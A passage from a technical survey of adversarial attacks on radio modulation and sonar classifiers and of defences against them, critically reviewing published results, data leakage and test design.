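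**Making QPSK look like 16QAM.** QPSK has one point in each quadrant of the I/Q plane, and 16QAM has four. The sender replaces each QPSK symbol with a randomly chosen 16QAM point from the same quadrant. The friendly receiver decodes the 16QAM point and keeps only the quadrant. The remaining difference from true 16QAM is

D = log₂ K − (1/M) · Σ H(pₘ)

where M is the number of original symbols, K the number of alternatives for each, and H(pₘ) the entropy, or randomness, of the choice for symbol m. In the simulation, four neural networks tried to identify the original modulation:

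| Probabilities of the four points | D | Networks' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 bits | High, and rises with signal-to-noise ratio |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.15 bits | Much lower, and falls with signal-to-noise ratio |
| 0.25 each | 0 bits | Falls to zero |

The bit error rate lies between those of QPSK and 16QAM. When all symbols are equally likely, three quarters of them are much closer to a quadrant boundary than in ordinary QPSK. Keeping the error rate at one in 1,000 then takes about 6.4 dB more power, or more than four times as much.

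The disguise also protects the message less than the classifier's zero accuracy suggests. In the usual labelling of 16QAM, two of each symbol's four bits give the quadrant, so an eavesdropper who decodes the signal as 16QAM receives the whole message mixed with random bits. Wang and Wang suggest changing how the points are grouped during transmission, but groups that don't follow the quadrants would cause more bit errors. An earlier scheme, *CBM* (2014), always transmits the densest constellation. It also shuffles the symbols cryptographically and uses coding to recover some of the lost robustness.

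A sender can make 16PSK look simpler by using fewer constellation points and encoding the remaining information in how long each symbol lasts. Wang and Wang turned 16PSK into a nine-point scheme in which a symbol lasts one or two periods. If all symbols are equally common, this cuts the data rate by a third. Bit errors fell at high signal-to-noise ratios but rose at low ones, where misjudging one duration can spoil the symbols that follow. The classifier networks' accuracy dropped sharply, but the nine-point scheme wasn't among the ten modulations in the data set, so an eavesdropper trained to recognise it might do better.

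The sender can also split a 16QAM symbol into three simpler signals, each with four possible points, and send them from separate antennas. The sender must know each signal's channel and adjust the signal for it, so that the three add up to 16QAM at the friendly receiver. The receiver needs no modification.

### Do expert features resist perturbations?

Wang and Wang tested expert-feature classifiers only on the three-antenna design. The eavesdropper separated the three signals and had to label each as 4QAM or 16QAM. All three classifiers failed to label the signals as 16QAM, but each antenna was actually sending a four-point signal. Wang and Wang did not test gradient-made perturbations against these classifiers, so their paper provides no evidence of its own for the objection.

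Hameed and colleagues had tested this in 2019 with a decision tree that used expert features. When the transmitter disguised its modulation, the tree was less accurate than the neural network at most noise levels and about equally accurate at some high signal-to-noise ratios, so the objection does not hold as a general rule. Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, also found that perturbations crafted using a neural network misled decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other conventional methods. However, those classifiers took raw I/Q samples, so the result is weak evidence about expert features.

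The perturbation's strength may explain some of the disagreement. Classifiers commonly use features that measure how much a signal's amplitude varies. One example is the average fourth power of the amplitude divided by the square of the average power. Without noise, this ratio is 1 for QPSK symbols and 1.32 for 16QAM. A perturbation that alternately raises and lowers the amplitude of QPSK symbols by 10%, which is −20 dB relative to the signal, increases the ratio only to 1.04. With 7% of the signal's power, as in Hameed's tests, the same pattern increases it to 1.24, which is closer to the 16QAM value than to the QPSK value.

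Expert features remain useful to an eavesdropper with a clear signal. Yin (2026), in *Deep Meets Classical*, found that a classifier using them beat a small neural network at high signal-to-noise ratios but lost to it at low ones, and that combining the two worked best overall. A tester should therefore try each disguise against both classifiers and their combination, while keeping the friendly receiver's bit error rate and data rate fixed. For QPSK, the perturbation may need about 4 dB of extra power, compared with 6.4 dB for random mapping, but the 4 dB figure assumes that the sender knows the eavesdropper's network.

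## Sonar and underwater sound

Passive sonar only records the noise of ships, while active sonar sends out pulses and forms an image of the seabed from the echoes. An attacker can mislead a passive-sonar classifier only by changing the ship's noise or adding another sound, and an active-sonar classifier only by changing the object, the seabed around it or the echoes.

Few researchers have studied either kind of attack. Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024), in *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, counted only four papers on adversarial attacks against sonar networks. All four worked on images or spectrograms, not on sound in water.

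### What a passive classifier receives

A ship's noise combines steady tones from rotating machinery with a broad rushing sound that swells and fades as the propeller blades turn. Older recognition systems used hand-designed summaries of this noise, while most neural networks now take spectrograms as input, according to *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026).

| Input | How software computes it | What it brings out |
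|---|---|---|
| LOFAR spectrum | Fourier transforms of long stretches of sound | Machinery tones, as narrow lines |
| DEMON spectrum | Fourier transform of the noise's slowly varying loudness | Rotation rate of shaft and blades |
| Log-Mel spectrogram | Fourier transforms of short stretches, summed into bands, then a logarithm | Overall pattern of loudness by frequency and time |
| MFCC | Cosine transform of each log-Mel column | A compact summary of each column |

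Mel bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. With the usual formula and 128 bands up to 8 kHz, neighbouring bands are about 14 Hz apart at the bottom of the scale and 170 Hz apart at the top.

### The 2023 attack on ship-noise spectrograms

In *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) published what they described as the first adversarial attack in this field. They used two sets of real recordings, ShipsEar from Spain and DeepShip from Canada, cut into five-second clips. They trained two convolutional networks and two transformers on log-Mel spectrograms. Without an attack, all four models correctly classified more than 90% of the ShipsEar clips and at least 78% of the DeepShip clips.

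The attacker knew each network completely and used the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent. Feng and colleagues put the overall fall in accuracy at about 70% on both data sets when the iterative method used stronger perturbations. Their results for that method on ShipsEar, which has five classes, were:

| Network | Accuracy at step size 0.01 | At 0.03 | At 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
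| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 83.8% | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| DenseNet169 (convolutional) | 53.1% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| STM (transformer) | 23.3% | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| UATRT (transformer) | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison that makes the transformers look much more fragile at the smallest step was uneven. Feng and colleagues scaled the spectrograms to a standard deviation of 1 for the convolutional networks and 0.5 for the transformers, so the same step was twice as large for the transformers relative to the spread of their input. When they tried both scalings on every network, a standard deviation of 1 generally gave better accuracy under attack. They suggest that the smaller scaling amplifies high-frequency perturbations, but the difference in relative step size is a simpler explanation. Step size may also partly explain their finding that MFCC inputs withstand attacks better than log-Mel ones, because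 equal steps in the two features don't correspond to equal changes in the sound.

The reported strength of the perturbations is also doubtful. With the fast gradient sign method, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.06 multiplies the perturbation's power by 36, or 15.6 dB, but the published ratio of signal to perturbation falls by only 7 to 8.4 dB. That is about the drop that would result from using amplitudes instead of powers in the decibel formula for power. The stated range of 14 to 25 dB therefore shouldn't be compared with ratios from other tests.

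Feng and colleagues also describe the perturbations as imperceptible to human hearing, but they judged this from the spectrograms and the ratios, without turning any spectrogram back into sound. They report no control with random noise, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from the perturbations' design rather than from added noise in general.

### Recordings that give the answer away

The clean accuracies in that test are probably too high. Feng and colleagues used 70% of the five-second clips for training and the rest for testing, so clips from one recording could be in both sets. A network can then recognise the recording by its background noise, distance and equipment instead of learning to recognise the type of ship.

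Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, measured how much this matters. They trained the same transformer on three sets of ship noise, first with clips or recordings divided at random and then with every vessel confined to one side:

| Data set | Accuracy, random division | Accuracy, vessels kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip | 82.6% | 66.5% |

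The drop is largest for VTUAD, which in this version contains only five tankers and nine passenger ships. A careful split leaves perhaps one tanker for testing, so the 41.6% is uncertain. The variety of vessels matters more than the amount of recording. In UniqueShip, doubling the number of vessels raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the recording time raised it by about one point.

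Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2026), in *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings*, found the same recording cues in networks that had never been trained on ship noise. They passed ship recordings through existing audio networks, grouped the outputs by similarity, and scored how well the groups matched known labels, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. For one network on ShipsEar, the groups scored 0.22 against ship type and 0.66 against the individual recording. Part of that gap may be because they used more groups for the second comparison, which tends to raise this score. A simple linear classifier trained on the same outputs could still identify the ship type, so recording cues are dominant but avoidable.

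Duplicates cause a related error when the task is to recognise an individual vessel. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* reports that one public collection lists some ship passages under several recording numbers. Merging these duplicates removed the network's apparent advantage of 16 to 21 percentage points over an automated comparison of machinery tones. The network then ranked the right vessel first in 25% of searches among 40 vessels, and the tone comparison did so in 26%.

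An inflated baseline accuracy makes an attack look more effective than it is. Suppose an attack on VTUAD leaves 200 of 1,000 clips correctly classified, however the tester divided the data, and corrects none that were already wrong. With a random division, accuracy falls by 69 percentage points and the fooling rate is 77%. With vessels kept apart, accuracy falls by 22 points and the fooling rate is 52%. The extra successes under the random division are clips that the classifier would have got wrong without the attack if the ship had been new to it. The attack may also have worked by masking a faint recording cue that would be absent at sea.

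Hashemi and colleagues recommend keeping all clips of one vessel in the same data split, doing the same with background recordings from one day, and publishing the splits. This isn't always possible. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification (2026)* notes that a pre-cut version of ShipsEar lacks the identifiers needed to check whether clips in different splits come from the same recording.

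Black-box tests also need a check for overlap between the surrogate's training data and the target's. DeepShip, VTUAD, UniqueShip and ONCship all contain recordings from the same Canadian observatory, so a surrogate trained on one and a target trained on another may have been trained on the same ships, recorded by the same hydrophones. When Cao and colleagues added ONCship recordings to DeepShip's training data, they used only vessels that don't appear in DeepShip. A tester could likewise separate the attacker's data from the defender's by vessel.

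### From an altered spectrogram to a sound

Feng's perturbed spectrograms are level 1 evidence and can't be played directly as sound. A log-Mel spectrogram contains no phase, and each band merges several frequencies, so many different sounds can produce the same values. Other combinations of values match no sound at all. If each window of sound lasts 50 milliseconds, its Fourier transform can't separate tones less than about 20 Hz apart, but the lowest Mel bands are only 14 Hz apart. Neighbouring low bands must therefore rise and fall largely together in any real sound, but the attack can change each one independently. As with radar pulses, converting the altered spectrogram to a signal and back would change it.

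The attack also lowers many of the values. To do that, a loudspeaker would have to cancel part of the ship's noise, which requires the same precise control of phase as cancelling a radar echo.

Perturbing the waveform avoids the conversion. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019) did this to attack five networks that classify everyday sounds. Four of the networks took log-Mel spectrograms as input and one took the waveform. Two of the more complex attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time with perturbations over 40 dB below the sound. With a perturbation at −20 dB, the fast gradient sign method succeeded 31% of the time and white noise 21%, so random noise could achieve much of this simpler attack's effect.

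At most 10% of the elaborate attacks transferred to another network, and at most 0.2% transferred to the network that took the waveform as input. These low rates are weak evidence that such classifiers are safe from a black-box attacker, because both attacks search for the smallest change that fools one particular network, which leaves little margin for fooling another.

### What water does to a perturbation

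Sound travels at about 1,500 m/s in water. Suppose a device 300 m to the side of a ship picks up the ship's noise and transmits a perturbation in response. The noise takes 0.2 seconds to reach the device, so if the hydrophone is far away at right angles to the line between the ship and the device, the perturbation arrives about 0.2 seconds after the noise it was meant to alter. The ship's steady tones are predictable, but the rushing sound of its propeller isn't. A sound source separate from the ship would therefore need a universal perturbation, or one designed only for the tones.

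**Movement.** A source approaching at speed v raises a frequency f by about f·v/c, where c is the speed of sound. At 5 m/s, a 1 kHz tone rises by

1,000 × 5 / 1,500 ≈ 3.3 Hz

The same motion compresses the whole sound by 0.33%, so a five-second perturbation ends 17 milliseconds early. For a radio signal, the same speed changes the frequency by less than two parts in 100 million.

The effect of this shift depends on the classifier's input. Mel bands near 1 kHz are about 33 Hz apart, so a shift of 3.3 Hz hardly changes the spectrogram. A LOFAR spectrum that separates tones 1 Hz apart would show the tone three frequency bins away from its intended place. If the loudspeaker is fixed to the ship, its sound shifts with the ship's own tones. If the loudspeaker is separate and stationary, its phase drifts relative to a 1 kHz tone from the moving ship by 3.3 cycles a second, or about 17 cycles during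 a five-second clip.

**Echoes.** Sound also reaches the hydrophone after bouncing off the surface and the seabed. For a source 5 m deep and a hydrophone 100 m deep, 1 km apart horizontally, the path by way of the surface is 1 m longer than the direct one. This difference is one wavelength at about 1.5 kHz, and a calm surface reverses the sound's phase, so the reflected copy cancels the direct sound. At 2 km, the difference is half a wavelength and the two copies reinforce each other. A component of a perturbation at this frequency could therefore vanish at 1 km and double in amplitude at 2 km.

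An attacker could use expectation over transformation to optimize a perturbation across many speeds, ranges and echoes. A tester should apply the same variations to the ship's noise without the perturbation.

### Telling the ship from the added source

Many sonars combine hydrophones into an array. The receiver delays each hydrophone's signal so that sound from one direction adds up and sound from elsewhere partly cancels. A line of 32 hydrophones spaced for 1 kHz is about 24 m long and forms a beam roughly 3° wide. A loudspeaker 200 m to the side of a ship 2 km away is almost 6° from the ship, so an array aimed at the ship weakens the loudspeaker's sound by about 13 dB or more relative to the ship's. A perturbation sent at −14 dB would reach the classifier at about −27 dB or lower.

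At 10 km, the same loudspeaker is only about 1° from the ship, inside the beam. At 100 Hz, near many machinery tones, the beam is ten times as wide, and the array can't separate the loudspeaker from the ship even at 2 km. Testing with one hydrophone therefore overstates how well some attacks work against arrays, but not others. Mounting the loudspeaker on the ship removes the difference in direction.

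Transmitting also risks giving away the attacker's position. *On Distributed Sensing and Adversarial Localization of Narrowband Acoustic Sources (2026)* used several receivers on a lake, without a towed array, to find a loudspeaker on a remote-controlled boat. The system located it in nine of ten trials, with an error below 2 m. It is meant to protect underwater data centres from sounds that disturb their disk drives. An earlier study, *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance (2025)*, ran 15 trials in shallow water, with a filter centred on the expected tone.

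In both experiments, hydrophones located a hostile source, but under easy conditions. The 2026 attacks came from no more than 15 m away. Neither study tested a faint perturbation hidden beneath a ship's broadband noise, which would be harder to find than a tone at short range.

### An experiment in air

The closest test with transmitted sound took place on land. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) studied classifiers of everyday sounds, including gunshots and screams. Many such classifiers build on CLAP, a family of public networks that match sounds to written descriptions. The attacker had access to the public networks but not to the system under attack.

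They generated new sounds instead of adding a faint perturbation to existing ones. They trained an audio generator on one class, such as gunshots, and steered it towards sounds that the public networks matched to another class. They used separate audio networks to check that the results still counted as gunshots. They then played these sounds through a loudspeaker outdoors, amid heavy background noise, and recorded them with an iPhone. A system that shared no parameters with the public networks gave the recordings the attacker's chosen label 18% to 19% of the time.

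This is level 4 evidence, but for research systems, not a deployed gunshot detector. To interpret the success rate, a tester would need to know how often ordinary sounds played through the same equipment receive the chosen label. The method would suit an underwater decoy, which can play any ship noise. A real ship can only add to its own noise, not replace it.

### Attacks on side-scan sonar images

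A side-scan sonar sends fan-shaped pulses to both sides of a moving vehicle, and each pulse produces one line of an image of the seabed. Software converts the delay of each echo into distance, normally by assuming a sound speed of 1,500 m/s, as *Geometry-Driven Opti-Acoustic Co-Registration and View-Invariant Reflectivity Mapping for Side-Scan Sonar (2026)* explains. If the true speed is 1,470 m/s, an object 50 m away appears to be 51 m away. A tester should include such ordinary distortions alongside any attack.

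Ma, Jiang and Yu (2023), in *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification*, wanted perturbations that reflect how these images form. A Lambertian surface scatters sound equally in all directions apart from a dependence on angle. In a simple version of the model, the brightness of a pixel is

I = Φ · R · cos θ

where Φ is the strength of the arriving sound, R the reflectivity of the seabed, and θ the angle between the sound and a line perpendicular to the surface. The attack factors an image into three parameters of this kind and calculates how the loss changes with each. For reflectivity, the chain rule gives

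∂L/∂R = (∂L/∂I) · Φ · cos θ

The attack then adjusts the parameters and computes a new image from them. On a data set with three classes, it cut the accuracy of a convolutional network to 7.3% in one step and to zero with repeated steps. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

The formula keeps some physical limits that a pixel attack ignores. In an acoustic shadow, Φ is almost zero, so changing the seabed's reflectivity there has almost no effect. That limit disappears if the attacker may also raise Φ. Using the model also doesn't make the attack buildable, because someone would still have to reshape or resurface the seabed patch by patch. Such an attack is level 2 evidence with simplified physics. *A Geometrically Consistent Matching Framework for Side-Scan Sonar Mapping (2025)* says the Lambertian model may not capture complex scattering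 on some seabeds and suggests models that account for sediment and roughness.

### Testing safety properties, and the cost of retraining

In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) used projected gradient descent to test a detector that an underwater vehicle could use to find harbour walls. They defined two safety properties, which require the detector to keep its answer when every pixel changes by a small percentage and when some lines of the image darken. The darkened lines simulate a fault they had recorded in a storm, when the sonar came out of the water and left black lines in the image.

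For each wall, they searched for the smallest change at which the attack succeeded within two minutes. The median was a change of 0.7% per pixel for the first property and a darkening of 4.6% for the second. After retraining on the successful attacks, the medians rose to 1.4% and 6.4%. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 1.85%" is the rise in the second median, in percentage points of pixel brightness. As the researchers acknowledge, a failed attack doesn't prove that the property holds, because a stronger search might succeed.

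Retraining also changed the detector's results on recordings without an attack:

| Detector | Boxes found, calm | False detections, calm | Boxes found, storm | False detections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 76 | 74% | 143 |
| Retrained on pixel changes | 54% | 15 | 53% | 32 |
| Retrained on dark lines | 53% | 24 | 56% | 46 |

The retrained detectors raise fewer false alarms, so Aubard and colleagues regard them as more reliable, but they also miss many more objects. In minehunting, the extra misses would outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms. Average precision, which covers all confidence thresholds, rose by at most 0.04 in these tests. Much of the change may therefore be something an operator could achieve by raising the original detector's confidence threshold.

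Other sonar defences also train on altered data. *Training with Noise Adversarial Network (2020)* generated disturbances during training, which improved both detection and resistance to noise. Ma, Jiang and Yu found that training on their Lambertian examples made the classifier more robust. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things (2026)* reports that suitable training examples are harder to make for passive sonar. It also reports that classifiers can mistake dolphin and whale clicks for mechanical sources, so natural sounds belong in the test too.

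### The missing trial in water

As of early December 2026, no tank, lake or sea trial of an adversarial attack on a sonar classifier appears to have been published. The work from 2025 and 2026 described here has improved the data and located hostile sound sources, but it hasn't tested whether a sound designed to mislead a network still does so after travelling through water.

A first trial of a passive sonar classifier could use a small boat carrying an underwater loudspeaker, with the classifier trained on other boats. The boat would pass the same hydrophones repeatedly at the same speed and distances. On different passes, the loudspeaker would stay silent, play the designed perturbation, or play noise that matches the perturbation's power in each frequency band. Recording each hydrophone separately would let the tester later compare a single hydrophone with an array and check whether a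 listener could have noticed the loudspeaker.

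## Making a classifier harder to mislead

A defender can train the classifier on attacked examples, clean the input before classifying it, check the answer before acting on it, or observe the target again. Each of these has a drawback even when nobody is attacking, usually lower accuracy or more false alarms, so a tester needs to measure the drawback as well as the protection.

### Training on adversarial examples

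Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Its usual objective, which Mądry and colleagues made standard in 2017, is

minimise over θ: E[ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack. At each update, the training program computes a perturbation that raises the current network's loss, then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed input. The program can't reuse old perturbations because the network keeps changing. With a ten-step attack, each update needs about 11 gradient calculations instead of one.

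The program can only approximate the maximum, so the network learns to resist the perturbations that one particular attack finds. Peng and colleagues showed in 2022 how narrow this protection can be. They retrained AConvNet once on images with three artificial scatterers and once on the pixel perturbations of projected gradient descent (PGD), with a limit of 4 grey levels. The table gives the accuracy of each version:

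| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training on scatterers lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point, but three scatterers still caused errors in more than half of the images. To save time, Peng and colleagues trained against a weak version of their attack, with one starting candidate and 20 steps instead of 100 candidates and 90 steps. Training against a stronger version might have given more protection.

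Neither kind of training protected against the other attack. PGD training hardly helped against scatterers, which are much brighter than a limit of 4 grey levels allows. Training on scatterers made the network much more vulnerable to PGD than it had been with no defence.

Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, wanted adversarially trained SAR classifiers to run on the limited computers of small satellites. They trained three networks with ten-step PGD and tested them with 20 steps, both with a limit of 8 grey levels. Besides MSTAR, they used FUSAR-Ship, a set of ship images from which they took five classes:

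| Network | MSTAR, clean | MSTAR, attacked | Ships, clean | Ships, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 54.5% | 42.4% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 52.1% | 41.8% |

On the ship images, the networks lost little accuracy under attack, but they weren't accurate to begin with. They had only 500 training images. Some classes were much more common than others, so a network that always predicted the most common class could score well above 20%.

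Wickramasinghe and colleagues then removed the less useful parts of each network and stored most of the remaining weights as 8-bit numbers. AlexNet became 18 times smaller, while its accuracy under attack on MSTAR fell only from 75.4% to 73.1%, so a robust classifier doesn't have to be large. They compared adversarially trained networks before and after compression, which doesn't show what effect the training itself had. They also tested with the same kind of attack they had used in training. Given Peng's results, the MSTAR scores are weak evidence of how these networks would perform against reflectors.

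### When the loss of clean accuracy is worth it

In modulation recognition, the cost can be much higher. Maroto and colleagues were the first to propose adversarial training for this task, by their own account. They tested it on the 24 modulations of RadioML 2018.01A, using perturbation-to-signal ratios of −25, −20 and −15 dB:

| Network and training | Clean | −25 dB | −20 dB | −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
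| ResNet, ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet, trained at −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet, trained at −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |
| Simpler network, ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Simpler network, trained at −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| Simpler network, trained at −15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |

The clean accuracies are low partly because the data set includes signals much weaker than the noise. Training against stronger perturbations helped the simpler network withstand attacks but made ResNet worse at every strength, so the strength used in training should be tuned for each network.

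Some of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. In a smaller experiment with 11 modulations, the adversarially trained network could no longer distinguish 16QAM from 64QAM. Maroto and colleagues suspect that a perturbation at −20 dB is strong enough to turn one into the other. If so, no amount of training could make a classifier identify both correctly.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Training ResNet at −20 dB lowers its accuracy by 24.7 percentage points on clean signals and raises it by 14.8 points on signals attacked at the same strength. If every error is equally harmful, this training is worthwhile only when attackers perturb more than 63% of all signals. The threshold is 29% for the simpler network and about 2% for Peng's network trained on scatterers and attacked with three of them. A defender could also keep both versions of a network and switch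 to the robust one when an attack is likely.

*A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense* suggests that the loss of clean accuracy can be smaller in modulation recognition. Its training method uses weaker perturbations for signals that are already close to being misclassified. It also softens the labels of strongly perturbed signals so that the network doesn't learn to be certain about them. On 11 modulations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, clean accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 74.5% for the undefended network. With 1,000 test signals, the one-point difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a large loss.

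A defender can protect against more kinds of attack by including several in training. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) does this for modulation recognition, producing the adversarial examples with a set of attack methods and a set of surrogate models. A tester should then leave at least one kind of attack out of training and use it only in the test. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the protection extends to new kinds of attack.

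### Denoising the signal

Another approach leaves the classifier alone and tries to remove the perturbation from its input. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, adapted an image generator called JiT (Just image Transformers) to radio signals. They mixed each clean signal x with random noise n,

xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·n

where t = 1 means pure signal and t = 0 pure noise. They then trained a network to predict the clean signal from the mixture. Their training loss simplifies to

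L = E[ ‖x̂ − x‖² / (1 − t)² ]

where x̂ is the prediction. Dividing by (1 − t)² makes errors count more when the mixture is nearly clean, as an attacked signal is.

To clean a signal, the defender gives the network the signal and a value of t, as if the signal were a mixture with the amount of noise that t represents, and passes the output to the classifier. A lower t removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal. The classifier identified only 37.7% of clean signals correctly at t = 0.70, compared with 80.4% at t = 0.90. Under the weakest PGD attack, accuracy peaked at 45.0% with t = 0.80.

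Liu and colleagues settled on t = 0.85 for their main comparison. They used the 24 modulations of RadioML 2018.01A at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB and tried seven attacks, each at several strengths:

| Attack | Accuracy, weakest version | Accuracy, strongest version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| PGD | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| Repeated fast gradient sign method | 40.3% | 35.4% |
| The same with momentum | 34.6% | 22.8% |
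| AutoAttack (a combination of four attacks) | 46.7% | 37.8% |
| DeepFool | 62.2% | 60.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| NES (estimates gradients from queries) | 66.2% | 43.0% |

The high scores against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are the least impressive. Both attacks search for the smallest change that crosses the classifier's boundary, so even slight cleaning can push the signal back across it.

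Liu and colleagues compared the denoiser with a classifier trained on PGD examples. They reported that the denoiser's accuracy on clean signals was 10.2% higher in relative terms, which puts the adversarially trained classifier at about 63.5%. Under the strongest DeepFool attack, that classifier scored 30.2%, half the denoiser's accuracy. The denoiser was also faster to train because it needs only clean signals, taking 1.21 hours on one graphics processor compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training.

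However, Liu and colleagues don't say whether any attack took the denoiser into account, and some results suggest that none did. AutoAttack should be at least as damaging as PGD, but it did less damage. At t = 0.70, the classifier was slightly more accurate on signals under weak PGD attack than on clean ones. Both results would make sense if the perturbations were designed for the classifier alone and the denoiser then disrupted them. If the attacks on the adversarially trained classifier were designed for that classifier, the comparison was biased towards the denoiser. An attacker who has both the denoiser and the classifier can compute a gradient through the pair.

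### Compressing the signal

*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) instead compresses the signal into a very small code. Its network converts 1,024 I/Q samples into 64 lists of numbers and replaces each list with an entry from a codebook of 128. Choosing one of 128 entries takes 7 bits, so the signal shrinks to 64 × 7 = 448 bits. The original samples, stored as 2,048 numbers at 32 bits each, take 65,536 bits, about 146 times as much.

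A simple codebook with just two entries, 0 and 1, shows how this can remove a perturbation. Suppose the software rounds each value to the nearer entry:

| Clean value | Value after a change of +0.1 | Entry before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 and 1 |

In the first row the perturbation disappears, but in the second it becomes ten times as large. Compression therefore protects well only if few values lie near a boundary, or if the classifier tolerates a few wrong entries. The real system picks entries at random, with close matches much more likely to be chosen.

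Training balances two quantities. In simplified form, it maximises

I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

where Z is the code, Y the correct label and X the signal. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The code should therefore reveal as much as possible about the modulation and as little as possible about everything else in the signal. The weight β sets the balance.

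Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic built two versions. One classifies the code directly. The other rebuilds a signal from the code and passes it to an ordinary classifier. They attacked six types of waveform with the fast gradient sign method and PGD. With PGD and a limit of 0.1 on each value, the results were:

| System | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | About 33% |
| Classifier that reads the code | About 90% |
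| Signal rebuilt from the code, then classified | Over 95% |
| Signal rebuilt without a codebook, then classified | 54% |

On clean signals, the classifier that reads the code scored 99.5%, slightly below the ordinary one's 100%. The last row of the table shows that most of the protection came from the codebook rather than from rebuilding the signal.

The second and third rows may not be comparable. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier that reads the code and attacked it directly, but the attack on the version that rebuilds the signal appears to have targeted only the ordinary classifier behind it. That version's higher score may therefore reflect a less informed attacker. Even the 90% needs further checking, because choosing entries at random can give PGD misleading gradients without making the classifier safe.

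The task was also easy, because the signals had little noise and the researchers assumed that a receiver had already corrected them for channel effects. The results are level 1 evidence. A 448-bit code may be enough to distinguish only six waveforms, but such strong compression might remove the finer details that a classifier needs to separate 16QAM from 64QAM or identify individual transmitters.

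### Combining several classifiers

A perturbation designed for one network may not fool another, so a defender can average the outputs of several networks. *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries* (Sahay, Brinton and Love, 2020) reported that perturbations designed for networks that classify I/Q samples transferred weakly to networks that classify the samples' Fourier transforms.

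In their 2021 study, Sahay and colleagues turned this into a defence by averaging the probabilities from eight networks, four for each type of input. They trained all eight on extra copies of the signals with added noise. Suppose there are only two labels, and a fooled network gives the right one a probability of 0.1, while a network that isn't fooled gives it 0.8. If three of the eight networks are fooled, the average for the right label is 0.54, so the answer is still correct. If four are fooled, the average drops to 0.45 and the answer is wrong.

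They tested the ensemble on four modulations. The attacker used a different surrogate network and a perturbation about 10 dB below the signal:

| Defence | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None (the surrogate itself) | 22.2% |
| Ensemble of identical networks | 25.9% |
| One network trained with added noise | 47.9% |
| Network built on a compressed version of the signal | 65.3% |
| Ensemble with different networks and inputs | 90.5% |

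An ensemble of identical networks hardly helped, so the mixed ensemble's benefit came from the differences between its networks. But on four other modulations from the 2018 data set, the mixed ensemble did only about as well as the network built on compressed signals.

The attacker in these tests didn't know the ensemble existed. An attacker who knows about it can follow the gradient of the average over all eight networks. The 90.5% therefore measures how poorly one kind of attack transfers, not how well the ensemble withstands an attack designed for it.

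### Detecting an attack

A classifier can also refuse to answer when an input looks suspicious. In 2019, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller proposed using the ratio of a signal's highest power to its average power:

PAPR = max |z|² / mean |z|²

Each modulation has a typical range for the ratio of peak power to average power. If the classifier labels a signal QPSK but the ratio is unusual for QPSK, something may be wrong. Weakening the whole signal doesn't change the ratio, so the ratio can survive transmission better than a statistic based on amplitude alone. For example, a signal with a constant amplitude of 1 has a ratio of 1. A perturbation that alternately raises and lowers the amplitude by 10% increases the ratio to 1.21/1.01, or about 1.2.

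The ratio varies too much between signals for one value to reveal an attack, so Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller compared groups. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how likely such a gap would be by chance:

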